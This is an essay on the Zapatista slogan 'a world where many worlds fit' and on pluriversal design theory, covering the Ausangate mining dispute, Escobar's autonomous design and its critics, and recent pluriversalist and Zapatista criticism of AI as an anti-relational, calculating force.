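# Pluriversal design and "a world where many worlds fit" versus a single human future

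## Where the phrase comes from and what it opposes

The slogan "a world where many worlds fit" comes from the *Fourth Declaration of the Lacandon Jungle*, a manifesto that the Zapatista Army of National Liberation (EZLN) dated 1 January 1996. The EZLN is an armed movement in the southern Mexican state of Chiapas, and its members are mostly indigenous Maya people. Anthropologists and design theorists later used the slogan to argue for the pluriverse, a condition in which many worlds, each with its own practices and its own account of what exists, coexist and are connected without becoming the same. They contrast this with the belief that humanity has a single future, which some peoples will reach sooner than others. People who write about advanced artificial intelligence have recently given that belief a new form.

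Most of the manifesto attacks the Mexican government and calls for a new civic organisation. The prose becomes more like a poem only near the end, where the Zapatistas wrote that the world of the powerful has room only for the powerful and their servants. The famous line follows: "In the world we want many worlds to fit." The next sentence is about Mexico and describes the "Nation which we construct" as one where all communities and languages fit. In the Spanish original, in Radio Zapatista's *Hoy decimos*, "nation" is *Patria*, homeland, and "communities" is *pueblos*, which can mean peoples as well as villages. In this first use, the many worlds were above all the peoples of one country, and the Zapatistas were making a claim about their place in it.

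### What the Zapatistas demanded

The EZLN first appeared in public on 1 January 1994, the day the North American Free Trade Agreement took effect. Its fighters occupied four county seats in Chiapas, including the old colonial city of San Cristóbal de las Casas. Twelve days of war followed before the government declared a ceasefire. According to the peace organisation SIPAZ (2000), the government reported 145 deaths and the Zapatistas reported 1,000. The EZLN's first declaration asked for work, land, housing, food, health care, education, independence, freedom, democracy, justice and peace. None of these eleven demands mentioned many worlds. By the Fourth Declaration there were thirteen demands, with information and culture added.

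The Zapatista uprising was first of all about land. In *'A World Where Many Worlds Fit'*, the legal scholar Gómez Romero (2023) identifies its immediate cause as President Carlos Salinas's amendment of Article 27 of the constitution, which ended the redistribution of land to peasants and opened communal holdings to the market. Communities in the region had already fought for centuries against turning land into a commodity, because they saw it as both their livelihood and the basis of their existence as communities.

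On 1 March 1994 the EZLN (1994) published the demands it had taken to its first talks with the government. The fourth, in the Spanish text that the Argentine teachers' confederation CTERA (2020) reprinted, was for a new pact among the members of the federation that would end centralism and let regions, indigenous communities and municipalities govern themselves in politics, economics and culture. The sixth was a complaint that Chiapas supplied the country with oil and electricity while its own communities had no electric power.

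Accounts differ on when indigenous rights became central. Carlos Beas, who advised the EZLN, recalls in Schools for Chiapas' *Dialogues of San Andrés* that the first declaration contained no demand for them, and that the movement took them up only at the talks in San Andrés Larráinzar in 1995 and 1996. Beas is right about the first declaration, but the demands of March 1994 already included self-government, well over a year before those talks. The talks added a much larger constituency. Another adviser, Gilberto López y Rivas, counts at least 2,000 participants and nearly 40 indigenous peoples.

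The government and the Zapatistas signed the San Andrés Accords on 16 February 1996, six weeks after the Fourth Declaration. In the text held by the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), *The San Andrés Accords* (1996), the government promised to write indigenous peoples' right to "free determination" into the constitution. They would choose their own form of internal government and their own political, social, economic and cultural organisation within a framework "ensuring national unity", and secession was never part of this right. At the 1994 talks, a Zapatista commander had introduced himself to the government's negotiators as David, Tzotzil, wholly of Chiapas and wholly Mexican, and the delegates had unfolded the national flag.

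The EZLN accepted the accords but put its reservations on record. It said that the land question remained unsolved and that Article 27 still needed changing. It also wanted a guarantee that indigenous peoples could own communications media, including radio, telephones, computers and satellite access. The slogan shouldn't be read as a rejection of modern technology, because the people who wrote it had asked for electricity and satellites, and for control over how they used them.

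The government did not carry out the agreement. In late 1996, as Gómez Romero recounts, President Ernesto Zedillo vetoed the bill that would have made it law. The amendment that Congress passed in 2001 left out self-determination and the right to natural resources. A further reform in 2024 recognised indigenous communities as public bodies. It still omitted rights over territory, according to Carlos González, a lawyer and founding member of Mexico's National Indigenous Congress. Meanwhile, the Zapatistas set up their own governments without asking permission.

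### How the slogan met an older word

By the summer of 1996 the Zapatistas were applying the slogan beyond Mexico. That July, over 3,000 activists from more than 40 countries came to Chiapas for a meeting against neoliberalism, the politics of free trade and privatisation. In *Tomorrow Begins Today*, his closing remarks on 3 August, the EZLN's spokesman, Marcos, told them that "a world made of many worlds" had found itself in those mountains. The "worlds" now referred to movements from five continents. Marcos proposed that they form a network with no central command, a looser kind of unity than a homeland with a constitution.

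The word "pluriverse" has a separate history. People who use it usually trace their pluralism to the American philosopher William James, who argued in *A Pluralistic Universe* (1909) that reality may consist of many loosely joined parts that never form one all-inclusive whole. James thought such a world would be more like a federal republic than an empire. In *Uses of "the Pluriverse"*, Mercier (2019) lists James, Alfred North Whitehead and Gilles Deleuze as the philosophers recent writers on the subject cite most often. Some of these writers also cite the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who called the political world a pluriverse.

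Latin American scholars brought the word "pluriverse" and the Zapatista slogan together in the years after 1996. In *La revolución teórica del zapatismo*, Walter Mignolo, an Argentine theorist at Duke University, proposed treating Zapatismo as a revolution in theory. He held that such revolutions can start anywhere in society, not only in universities. The anthropologists Marisol de la Cadena and Mario Blaser put the slogan at the head of their collection *A World of Many Worlds* (2018), and Ashish Kothari and his co-editors did the same in *Pluriverse* (2019), a dictionary of alternatives to development.

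"Pluriverse" is mainly a word used by anthropologists and philosophers who took inspiration from the Zapatistas and other movements, as the Brazilian anthropologist Morel (2023) points out in *Um mundo onde caibam muitos mundos*. The theory is not the Zapatistas' own, and their slogan was a political demand before anyone made it a thesis about reality.

Still, the theorists' connection has some basis in the text. A few lines before the slogan, the Spanish has *Muchos mundos nos hacen*, "many worlds make us", and *Nosotros hacemos mundos verdaderos*, "we make true worlds". One English translation renders these as "Many worlds are made for us" and "We make true words", so its readers miss the suggestion that people and worlds make each other. Morel studied the Maya language Tzotzil with Zapatista teachers and learned from them that *bats'i*, "true", also means original to a place. Other peoples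 have their own *bats'i*. But not everything counts as *bats'i*. The teachers also spoke of work, food and schooling that cut people off from their land, and Morel takes these to be the false counterparts of true work, food and schooling.

It is unclear how much the teachers' account tells us about the declaration, since they were explaining their language to sympathetic foreigners some twenty years later. One critic, Pedro Pitarch, has accused the movement's non-indigenous militants of a kind of ventriloquism, speaking through its indigenous members. Morel favors the view that Maya, Marxist and Christian ideas shaped one another inside the movement. If so, the declaration may well reflect a Maya idea of truth, though it isn't a treatise on it.

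### Three things "many worlds" can mean

The phrase now has at least three meanings, and people cause much confusion by defending one against an objection to another. An invented case helps separate the meanings. A company wants to mine a mountain that the people of a nearby village regard as a living being to which they owe offerings.

On its mildest reading, the phrase means that there are many cultures in one world. If a mine is proposed on a mountain, for example, the mountain is what geologists describe, and the local villagers have beliefs about it that deserve respect. The state might protect the villagers' language and festivals, and perhaps fence off a shrine, but it would still decide whether the mine goes ahead.

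"Many worlds" can also mean many self-governing peoples. In that case the village decides about the mine, or can at least refuse it. Nobody has to settle what the mountain really is, any more than two countries need a common religion to respect a border. This reading best fits what the Zapatistas asked for between 1994 and 1996. Gómez Romero argues that they went further than ordinary multiculturalism, because they wanted redistribution of wealth as well as recognition. They also thought that identities form in dialogue with people who are different, not inside sealed cultures.

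The most ambitious reading is that there are many realities. On this view, the geologist's surveying and the villager's offerings bring different things into being rather than describe one object in two ways, and the mountain that receives offerings is as real as the one that contains ore. Mercier describes this as a move from the idea that cultures view one nature differently to the idea that a people's account of the cosmos helps make its world. The anthropologist Arturo Escobar's theory of design and the sociologist John Law's criticism of what Law calls the "one-world world" both depend on this idea.

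In practice, people and governments can accept one of these readings without the others. A government may celebrate every culture within its borders and give none of them any power. A people may govern itself and be certain that there is only one reality, its own. Someone may believe there are many realities without knowing who should hold title to the land. The readings also need different kinds of argument to support them. The record of 1994 to 1996 is good evidence that the Zapatistas wanted self-government, but a record of that kind could not show that reality is plural.

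Mercier raises a difficulty for the reading on which there are many realities. If each community has its own reality, that reality can be imposed on the community's members, and the differences among them disappear from view. Defenders of the reading object to the West for the same kind of imposition. Some of the villagers may want the mine, and some may have stopped believing in the offerings. Self-government raises a similar difficulty, because a self-governing community can still be unjust to its own members. The EZLN was aware of this. At San Andrés its delegates called the provisions on indigenous women insufficient, saying that these women suffered a triple oppression as women, as indigenous people and as poor people.

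### One road, one future

All three readings oppose the picture of history as a single road, with some peoples ahead and others behind. Its critics date the modern version to 1949, when President Harry Truman announced an American development programme for poorer countries. From then on, they argue, some two thirds of the world's people counted as "underdeveloped", a word that describes them by what they lack. The writer Helena Norberg-Hodge recalled a young man in an outlying village in Ladakh, in the Indian Himalayas, who assured her that the village had no poor houses. Some years later she overheard him asking an American tourist for help, because "we are so poor". The anecdote illustrates the critics' concern that people may come to judge their lives by a standard from somewhere else, though it isn't evidence about incomes.

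The criticism of development can go too far. The anthropologist Marc Edelman has pointed out that much development came from within poor countries. The Zapatistas, too, fought for health care, schools and electric light. The criticism therefore has to target the ranking of peoples, and the assumption that those ranked highest may decide how the rest should develop, rather than clinics and power lines. The Mexican government conceded this about its own past in the San Andrés Accords, where it agreed that indigenous peoples had lived under a legal order whose ideal was "cultural standardization and assimilation" and promised respect for "their ideas of development".

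The idea of a single path for humanity has since gained a more dramatic endpoint in superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Much writing on artificial intelligence treats "humanity" as one group, with one technology to build and one future to win or lose. Superintelligence does not exist yet, but as of December 2026 the strongest AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Alignment means making an AI system act on the values or intentions it is meant to serve. Whose values those should be is left open, and this is the first question for anyone who doubts that humanity has a single set.

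Two more terms describe how power might be distributed once such systems exist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, whether a state, an AI or a set of enforced norms. In a multipolar outcome, several states, firms or AI systems hold power and none can overrule the rest. The singleton corresponds only loosely to the single road, and the multipolar outcome only loosely to the pluriverse. A singleton might shelter thousands of cultures and even let them run their own affairs for as long as it chose, while several rival powers might all impose the same way of life.

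Counting the centres of power is therefore not enough. The Zapatistas also did not promise a place to every world. In the same passage, they wrote that some worlds are "lies and injustices". Anyone who makes that distinction, for a village or for the whole species, also has to say who decides which worlds continue.

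## The case for many worlds as a theory of design

The design theory of the pluriverse moves from a claim about reality to a conclusion about who should plan a village or a valley. A reader can accept some of the steps in between and reject others.

### How people produce a single reality

John Law's *What's wrong with a one-world world?* (2015) sets out the first step of the case. Law uses "one-world world" for the assumption that there is a single reality, which the modern West knows best and others only have beliefs about. On this view, everyone lives in the same natural world and cultures differ only in their opinions about it, so scientists have authority over what exists. Law argues that powerful institutions in the North have used this assumption to reduce indigenous realities to beliefs, which they can discount.

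Law argues that people *enact* a single nature, meaning that they bring it about and keep it going through their practices. This answers defenders of the one-world world, who would say that the container is simply there. The argument comes from science and technology studies, a field whose researchers watch what scientists, doctors and engineers do at work. For a mining ministry, for example, a mountain becomes one definite thing through such practices. Surveyors fix its boundaries, drillers take cores, a laboratory measures the grade of the ore, and a registry assigns the title. The ore body, the legal parcel and the catchment that a hydrologist would draw all have different edges, but officials reconcile these results in one file under one name. After a while people forget the reconciling and treat the file as a description of what was always there.

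So far, this is compatible with a single world, since the experts may have measured different aspects of the same mountain. Law goes further and holds that attempts to reconcile their results only ever partly succeed. He argues that even in the North, people take part in several realities that overlap without forming a single whole, and he calls the result a "fractiverse". If he is right, Westerners don't live in the one-world world either.

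The inference from conflicting practices to different realities is weak. When two tests for a tumour give different results, doctors look for the error, and this habit has served their patients well. But it is hard to deny Law's more modest point that institutions assemble their official account of nature through work that leaves things out.

### Ausangate and the mine

In December 2006, more than 1,000 peasants from villages at the foot of Ausangate, a mountain in the Peruvian Andes, gathered in the main square of Cuzco. They were protesting against a planned mining concession on Sinakara, a peak in the same chain. Sinakara holds a shrine that thousands of pilgrims visit every year, and ritual dancers and Catholic brotherhoods joined the march. In *Indigenous Cosmopolitics in the Andes*, Marisol de la Cadena (2010) describes going to the protest with a friend, Nazario Turpo, who lived in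 a village more than 15,000 feet up. At first she thought she and Turpo opposed the mine for the same reason.

De la Cadena opposed the mine because it would destroy the pastures where families graze alpacas and sheep. Nazario agreed, but he also thought that Ausangate, the mountain that presided over Sinakara, would not allow a mine there. It would get angry and might kill people. De la Cadena could not bring herself to think that a mountain would kill. But she couldn't treat Nazario's words as a metaphor either, because he had come to the square to prevent those deaths.

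De la Cadena calls Ausangate, which a geologist would call a mountain, an "earth-being", a translation of the Quechua *tirakuna*. An earth-being is a sentient entity with its own character. She once asked Nazario whether Ausangate was the same as Machu Picchu, thinking of both as heritage sites. Nazario said they were different. He knew Ausangate well enough to know what Ausangate liked, but he was only getting to know Machu Picchu, through his work with tourists, and did his best to please him. De la Cadena calls such an exchange an equivocation, a term she takes from the Brazilian anthropologist Eduardo Viveiros de Castro. In an equivocation, two people use the same word for different things, though neither has misunderstood the other's language.

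Many people in the district shared Nazario's view, including merchants and some who did not call themselves indigenous. The local notables agreed that Ausangate was sentient but disagreed about how dangerous its reaction would be and how to negotiate with it. The mayor, Graciano Mandura, who had a university degree in animal husbandry, told de la Cadena that the mine would drive away tourists. He added that the mountains demand respect, that inexplicable accidents happen without it, and that preventing them was part of a mayor's job.

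Suppose a ministry wants to treat these people fairly. It lists the ore, the water, the jobs and the pasture as facts. It lists the villagers' view of the mountain under beliefs, which it promises to respect. But only the facts can count as reasons about what the mine will do. Officials treat Nazario's warning as information about him rather than about the mountain. They may offer the villagers a ceremony or some compensation in response, while engineers assess the risk of landslides. If people die later, investigators will write of contamination or negligence. No official has to rule that Ausangate is not a being, because whoever listed the warning as a belief has already done so. De la Cadena concludes that states honour such beliefs only as long as nobody offers them as a rival to the scientific account of nature.

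Drawing on the French philosopher Bruno Latour, she traces the arrangement to a seventeenth-century quarrel between Thomas Hobbes and the chemist Robert Boyle. They divided representation so that scientists speak for things and politicians speak for people, which leaves no place for a mountain with a stake in a dispute. This would explain why two presidents with opposed economic policies reacted similarly. Rafael Correa of Ecuador blamed an "infantile" coalition for writing the rights of Pachamama, or Mother Earth, into the 2008 constitution. Alan García of Peru called sacred mountains an invention of old communists who had turned into environmentalists.

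De la Cadena wants the ministry and Nazario to disagree as equals, with the question of what the mountain is left open for both sides. The ministry would not have to believe him. Her best precedent is an alliance from the 1960s, when Nazario's father, Mariano, worked with Marxist organisers to take land back from a large estate. The Marxists wanted farmland for peasants, while Mariano was fighting for the *ayllu*, a community of people, animals, crops and mountains that care for one another. In *Mariano's cosmopolitics*, a chapter of her later book *Earth Beings* (2015), de la Cadena writes that members of an ayllu are not *from* a place but *are* the place, together with its other beings. The alliance won, though few of Mariano's allies learned what else he had been fighting for. The episode shows that people can act together without agreeing on what exists, and these allies did so without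 a theory of many worlds.

Tradition and industry overlap in this case. Nazario worked for a tourist agency and had helped to curate an exhibition in Washington. Andean peasants have mined since the Spanish conquest, and de la Cadena acknowledges that some of them side with the mine. Nazario and his neighbours specifically feared open-pit mining. Tunnels leave the mountain in place, so people can keep up relations with it, but an open pit can remove it in less than a year. When de la Cadena returned in 2008, the project was rumoured to have been abandoned, perhaps because it would not have been profitable, so this evidence doesn't show that the protest stopped it.

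De la Cadena and Mario Blaser, who has worked with the Yshiro people of Paraguay, call the study of such conflicts political ontology. An ontology is an account of what exists and how things are related, whether stated or built into practice. The study is called political because some people have the power to make their account the official one.

### From tools to ways of being

If people make their worlds through practices, whoever designs the tools for those practices helps to make the worlds. The computer scientist Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, a former minister in Salvador Allende's government in Chile, had reached a similar idea from a different starting point in *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986). *Ontological retrofitting*, a later essay on design in a time of crisis, quotes their central line, "in designing tools we are designing ways of being." Ontological design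 is the idea that people who design tools and institutions also design the kinds of beings they become.

A tool makes some actions easy and others awkward. People who use it every day come to notice what it handles well, and they begin to expect the same of each other. Winograd and Flores built an example, an office program called the Coordinator, which had workers label messages as requests, offers or promises so that everybody could see who had committed to what. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman objected in 1994 that such categories impose discipline on the people who must use them. Her criticism supports the theory, since she accepts that the program could change how colleagues dealt with one another, but it also raises the question of who chose that change.

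The design theorist Anne-Marie Willis used the phrase "design designs" to mean that people shape their world and it shapes them in turn. In *Designs for the Pluriverse* (2018), Arturo Escobar extended the idea from tools to whole ways of life. In one of his examples, an Amazonian longhouse where dozens live together forms people who think of themselves through their relations with others, while a suburb of single-family houses forms people who think of themselves as individuals with property. Escobar argues that modern design has mostly produced the second kind of person, along with the one-world world in which that kind seems natural.

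His examples are suggestive, but people also choose houses that suit who they already are, so comparing two house types can't show how much the buildings shape the people who live in them. Researchers could test the causal claim that buildings shape people case by case, and it does not depend on there being more than one reality.

### Autonomous design and the Cauca valley

If design makes people, a community that leaves its design to outsiders lets them decide what its members will become. Escobar instead proposes autonomous design, which a community carries out on its own terms to remain the community it is. *Autonomous Design* takes its definition from his book and gives the goal as contributing to communities' "realization as the kinds of entities they are". Communities can still change as they pursue this goal. Escobar had done fieldwork with black activists on Colombia's Pacific coast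 since 1993, and people there were creating new organisations to defend their territory.

Escobar bases the method on several presuppositions. Every community already designs itself. Its members are practitioners of their own knowledge, so an outside designer begins by recognising what they know. They first design a way to inquire into themselves and learn. Each design process includes a statement of problems and possibilities, and may lead to a model of the system that generates the problem.

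The last of these matters most in practice. Suppose children in a village keep falling ill from the water. An aid agency might see a lack of filters and supply some. Villagers who draw their own model might connect the illness to the wells, the wells to a plantation upstream, and the plantation to land their grandparents lost. They may still want filters, but they have also identified a land dispute that no outsider had raised, and they can decide which problem to tackle first.

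Escobar's largest example is a thought experiment about the Cauca River valley, around the city of Cali. Sugar cane covers much of the flat land, and since 1954 a regional corporation modelled on the Tennessee Valley Authority has guided the valley's development. Escobar imagines the valley decades from now as a region of small and medium-sized farms that grow fruit, vegetables and grain without industrial chemicals, linked by a network of modest towns. A team of activists, community organisers and academics would first create places where people could discuss such a future, then collect the projects already under way and build scenarios from them. He expects the valley's elites to find the idea unthinkable, and treats that reaction as a sign of how completely people have come to mistake one design for reality.

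The exercise has since become a project. In March 2019 the Interdisciplinary Humanities Center (2019) in Santa Barbara advertised a lecture by Escobar on the "early stages" of applying it. Escobar's curriculum vitae (2024) lists design work with communities in the valley from September 2018 onwards under the title Tapestry of Transitioners. A theory of design should eventually be judged by what people build with it, and these sources are evidence that the work has continued, but not that any cane fields have become vegetable farms.

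Some of Escobar's colleagues questioned the vocabulary. The design journal that published *Autonomous design and the emergent transnational critical design studies field* (Escobar, 2018) printed other scholars' remarks alongside it. Alfredo Gutiérrez Borrero proposed examining the word "design" and looking for its equivalents in other civilisations. His proposal bears directly on the first presupposition, that every community designs itself. If so, "design" covers planting, worship and raising children, and a professional term from industrial societies has become the name for what all peoples do.

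### Whether anyone can still be wrong

If Nazario's mountain is as real as the geologist's, it is hard to see how either of them could be mistaken. The anthropologist and anarchist David Graeber made this difficulty a political objection in *Radical alterity is just another way of saying "reality"* (2015). The dispute began when Graeber wrote that Ravololona, a charm used in Madagascar, cannot really keep hail off anyone's crops. Viveiros de Castro replied that anthropologists should not make such claims, because doing so puts a Western account of reality above the local one.

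Graeber answered from his fieldwork in Betafo, a community where he had worked between 1989 and 1991. People there argued about charms constantly, almost as entertainment. Many insisted that Ravololona was a fraud. Most of them thought some other charm probably worked, and a few trusted none. Graeber had therefore taken a side in an argument the Malagasy were already having. An anthropologist who said "the Malagasy" live in a reality where charms stop hail would have overruled the sceptics among them.

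Graeber's wider complaint is that the idea of separate realities protects everyone from criticism, including the powerful. Another anthropologist, Martin Holbraad, had written that the approach protects Western science and common sense as much as it protects "the native", which Graeber took as an admission of the problem. Under this approach, a Cuban diviner would have authority over Cuban divination but none over a physicist's account of time, and a Buddhist reformer with a message for all humanity could speak only for her own people.

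Someone must also decide where one reality ends and another begins. Before describing a people's reality, an anthropologist has to know who belongs to the people and whose word counts among them, and the people's own ideas cannot settle this without circular reasoning. The boundaries also change with the subject. Ideas about medicine are much the same across Madagascar, while ideas about ancestors vary by region. Graeber asked why, if villagers can share a reality with the whole island on one subject, they can't share one with Londoners on epidemics.

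He proposed instead that there is one reality and that no account will ever capture all of it. Many theories, including Malagasy ones, can then each be partly right about it, and any of them can be wrong.

De la Cadena's work offers a reply to Graeber, though she wrote before him and he was criticizing others. The worlds she describes are not sealed off from one another. She borrows the idea of partial connection from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in which two things are "more than one" but "less than two". She and Nazario protested against the same mine in the same square. The mayor worried about tourist income and angry mountains in a single conversation, without separating the two reasons. Where worlds overlap like this, a hydrologist can warn villagers that a spring is failing, and they can tell the hydrologist what the survey missed.

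The reply works, but the more that people in connected worlds can correct one another, the less the pluriverse differs from Graeber's one inexhaustible reality. In practice, de la Cadena and Graeber already held similar positions. De la Cadena did not come to believe that Ausangate kills, but she would not explain the idea away. Graeber concluded that the hail charm did not work, then granted that he might just possibly be wrong.

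### What crosses between worlds

The anthropologists Lucas Bessire and David Bond, in *Ontological anthropology and the deferral of critique* (2014), accuse the study of other realities of neglecting the forces that wreck people's lives in this one. Bessire had worked with Ayoreo-speaking people in the Gran Chaco, a dry forest region in Bolivia and Paraguay, including a group that had long avoided outsiders before fleeing the shrinking forest about a decade earlier. He found that this group had decided to give up the mythic order of the universe as immoral, even though they seemed as likely as any people to live in a world apart from modernity. After violence, deforestation and the arrival of missionaries, they had come to value rupture and transformation.

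Governments and aid organisations across the Americas increasingly sort indigenous people by whether they are different enough to deserve special protection. Because of the decision, these "ex-primitives" no longer qualified. Bessire and Bond fear that scholars who prize radical difference make such sorting look respectable.

Bond studies oil and its by-products, which spread far from their source. Air and water carry the industrial chemicals PCB and DDT to the Arctic, where they build up in the bodies of people who never used them. Waste from the Ok Tedi mine in Papua New Guinea poisoned a remote valley. Bessire and Bond add that hydrocarbons disrupted the climate, whereas much ontological writing blames "modernity", as if the cause were a mistake in philosophy. They insist on "a shared world of unevenly distributed problems".

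Bessire and Bond's charge fits some of their targets better than the Ausangate case. De la Cadena reported that mining concessions in Peru grew from about 7 million hectares in 2002 to about 13 million in 2007, and her distinction between tunnels and open pits is about machinery. The villagers would lose the mountain as a being and as pasture in the same event. Bessire and Bond praise Blaser for showing that native positions vary and can contradict each other. They also point out that he had to reconstruct the "Yshir ontology", because not all Yshiro shared it and it belonged most clearly to a traditionalist faction.

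Their criticism is more serious when applied to design. A village in the Cauca valley can redesign its farming but can't stop a sugar mill upstream from draining or polluting its river. Escobar's plan covers the whole valley, which is the right scale for managing water. At that scale, though, the community that is supposed to keep its identity includes the mill owners, and the plan would require them to become something else. The principle of autonomy offers no way to decide between the villages and the mill owners. That takes courts, land reform or some other authority over both parties, as well as a way to hear dissent within each village.

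### Who profits from the theory

The Bolivian sociologist Silvia Rivera Cusicanqui has attacked the scholars more than their conclusions. In *Ch'ixinakax utxiwa* (2012 in English), she accused Walter Mignolo and like-minded academics at American universities of building a small empire inside the larger one. She argued that professors in the North take ideas from Latin America as raw material, turn them into theory, and send them back under their own names. The professors collect the salaries and invitations while keeping their distance from indigenous movements. She wanted scholars to study the political economy of knowledge, meaning who gets paid and cited, and held that a theory of decolonisation is worth nothing without a practice.

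Escobar belonged to the same circle of scholars as Mignolo and taught for decades in North Carolina. By 2024 he was on a committee that advised Colombia's vice-president on international issues. In her essay on Ausangate, de la Cadena borrows Rivera Cusicanqui's phrase *indio permitido*, or "permitted Indian", for an indigenous person whose demands the state finds acceptable.

The theory can be true whoever profits from it, and de la Cadena at least names Mariano and Nazario Turpo, describes them as thinkers and politicians, and says what she learned from each. But the objection matters more here than in most fields, because autonomous design rests on the principle that people are practitioners of their own knowledge. In a project that honours this principle, it should be clear who controls the budget, whose names go on the publications, and whether the community can end the project, but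 Escobar's presuppositions leave these questions open.

### Whether the demand needs the theory

Even if there is only one reality, in which Ausangate is rock and ice, the villagers still live there, would lose pasture and income to the mine, and have not agreed to it. The kind of self-government the Zapatistas sought would give them a veto on those grounds alone. De la Cadena's argument about belief therefore needs qualifying, because a ministry that classes Nazario's warning as "beliefs" has settled what the mountain is but can still let the village decide about the mine.

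The theory matters more when a government overrides a local veto in the national interest, as most governments can. Officials will then weigh tonnes of ore against "culture", and a belief about a mountain will count for very little. Villagers would have a stronger case if they could also contest the official description of the mountain. Yet even this right can be justified without claiming that there are many realities. Law's modest point that officials assemble their account of nature and leave things out is enough, and so is Graeber's view that every account falls short of its object.

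Graeber thought realism was the better ground for the politics of many worlds. If values rest only on people asserting them, the wish for a world with room for many others is one more assertion, and a mining company can assert the opposite.

"Many worlds" may itself be a single story about everyone. A missionary who believes that one God made one world for all people cannot accept that hers is one among many, so a pluriversal theorist has to tell her that she is mistaken on this point. One defense appears in the opening passage of Christiane König's *Plädoyer für radikale politische Ontologien des Pluriversalen*, a German review of Escobar's books. It describes the pluriverse as "a tool" for making alternatives plausible to "one worlders" and for giving resonance to worlds that interrupt the one-world story. Another defender, Blaser, describes his own commitment to the pluriverse as a foundation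 that has no foundation, according to Bessire and Bond.

This removes the contradiction, because nobody has to believe in a tool. The missionary is free not to use it, but so is the mining company. To stop the company, the people of Ausangate need a rule that it must obey whatever it thinks a mountain is, such as a ban on destroying what another people lives by without that people's consent. Such a rule would also bind the missionary and the villagers.

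## What pluriversal thinkers and the Zapatistas say about AI

In 2026 Arturo Escobar applied his argument about design to artificial intelligence in a series of talks. On 28 February he opened a course at Lugar a Dudas, an arts space in Cali, and wrote in his script for the session, "Today, the principal anti-relational force is AI." On 23 September he lectured in Helsinki on a "revolution of care" as a response to the AI revolution, and he returned to that theme at the University of Cuenca, in Ecuador, on 21 October. *Pluralising Technology* (González Senosiain, 2026) follows the argument through the Cali script and the Cuenca lecture. In the same months a Zapatista spokesman published an attack on AI that made a different complaint.

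### Machines as a measure of peoples

Escobar (2025), in *The onto-epistemic limits of current American academic debates*, describes relationality as the radical interdependence of everything that exists. In his view, people and things come into being through their relations, rather than existing first and then entering into them. An anti-relational force, in this sense, would wear away the ties that make people who they are.

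Suppose a farmer in the Cauca valley finds her beans dying. She can ask a neighbour or a chatbot. The chatbot may well know more, but visiting the neighbour also brings news of a quarrel over water, an offer of seed, and a favour she will return at harvest. If most of the village stops making such visits, the community weakens without anyone having chosen it.

This could happen, but calling AI the *principal* such force ranks it above all others, and sugar cane is a strong rival in Escobar's own region. In the Cali script he writes that progress and "terricide" coincide in this sugar-growing valley. Terricide, a term from a movement of indigenous women founded by the Mapuche activist Moira Millán, means the killing of ecosystems, of peoples and of the spiritual life of a place. Cane growing did all this without AI. AI can also create ties, for instance by translating between two people who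 share no language. In Cuenca, Escobar called his analysis "a provisional, contestable hypothesis", which fits the evidence better than his claim in Cali that AI is the principal force.

The Cuenca lecture placed AI in a history of ranking peoples by their technology. Escobar recalled the world exhibitions, from the Crystal Palace in London in 1851 to St Louis in 1904, where organisers ranked peoples this way and displayed living people in human zoos. He also cited the historian Michael Adas, who studied how colonial powers judged societies by their machines. The peoples with the best machines counted as the most advanced, which helped justify their rule over the rest. González Senosiain hears the same ranking in today's talk of an AI race and the danger of being left behind.

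The comparison fits the vocabulary, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why governments worry. A country without a powerful technology may really be at the mercy of one that has it, whatever anyone thinks about progress. Escobar himself finds the vocabulary hard to avoid. In a conversation he published with de la Cadena (*Entramarse para pensar*, 2025), he says that Latin America is falling far behind in critical thinking about AI.

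### Whether the trouble is calculation or ownership

In Cuenca, Escobar also described AI as the expression of an "instrumentalising and calculating" ontology. He compared this to what the German philosopher Martin Heidegger called enframing, the habit of treating everything as stock to be ordered and used, such as seeing a forest as timber or a conversation as training data. On this view, the harm comes from the way of knowing and would remain even if the machines had kinder owners.

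The communications scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias focus on ownership. In *AI's Colonial Reckoning* (2026), they define colonialism as a drive to seize assets across the world for an elite, together with a mindset that justifies the seizure. They find both in the AI industry, which treats almost everything artists and writers make as training material. The historian Quinn Slobodian has objected that "colonialism" is at most a loose metaphor here and that ordinary capitalism explains what the companies do. Couldry and Mejias agree that capitalism still orders the world, but they trace how colonialism led to its present stage.

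Escobar makes two complaints about AI, and they lead to different demands. The first is that companies have taken what belongs to others. If that is the problem, payment, consent or a transfer of control would put much of it right. The second is that calculation itself does the damage, and if so, a data centre owned by a farmers' cooperative is no better than one owned by a corporation.

He writes most directly about what should replace the present course in "Pluriversal Horizons", a chapter with Michal Osterweil and Kriti Sharma in Majaca's collection *Incomputable Earth* (2026). *Incomputable Earth* rejects the idea that technology is the main answer to ecological crisis. It argues that climate breakdown is "incomputable", meaning that no optimising program or system of planetary management can resolve it. The claim is stronger when applied to decisions, because a program can find the cheapest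 way to cut emissions only after somebody has decided what counts as a cost, including whether to count the flooding of a burial ground. Applied to forecasting, the claim would be wrong, since computers model the climate rather well.

In their chapter, Escobar, Osterweil and Sharma call for a reorientation of technology, both in what people take to exist and in how they come to know it. They say AI reduces more and more of life to calculation under a veneer of unquestionable progress. They quote the Nigerian thinker Bayo Akomolafe, "The way isn't forward, it's awkward", to challenge the idea of a single path ahead. They also include the indigenous women's declaration on terricide, so that people who have lost land to earlier kinds of progress help define what went wrong.

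The constructive side of the programme is based on care. In his 2025 essay, Escobar argues that if everything depends on everything else, the only genuine ethics is care for all beings, and he wants people to redesign society on that basis. He distinguishes this from a more moderate project that would keep modern ideals such as democracy and progress but revise them. In AI, the moderate project would include pluralistic alignment, which tries to make AI systems serve many differing values. People who follow Escobar's more radical project would first ask where in their lives they could rebuild conscious interdependence, and how to cultivate "technologies of care". Those questions could be a useful starting point for a village assembly, but they are not yet specific enough for a programmer to write code from.

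Escobar also gives too little support for the step from interdependence to care. A parasite depends on its host and a plantation owner depends on cane cutters, but neither of these close relationships is caring.

### The Captain's complaint

The Zapatistas' *Art is a curse* (2026) calls AI a threat to the arts but judges theatre safe, "at least for now", because no machine can yet imitate the encounter between actors and an audience. The text is a speech that the Captain sent in February 2026 to a gathering in honour of a theatre director, and the EZLN published it on its website, Enlace Zapatista. The Captain is the latest persona of the spokesman who closed the 1996 meeting in Chiapas as Marcos.

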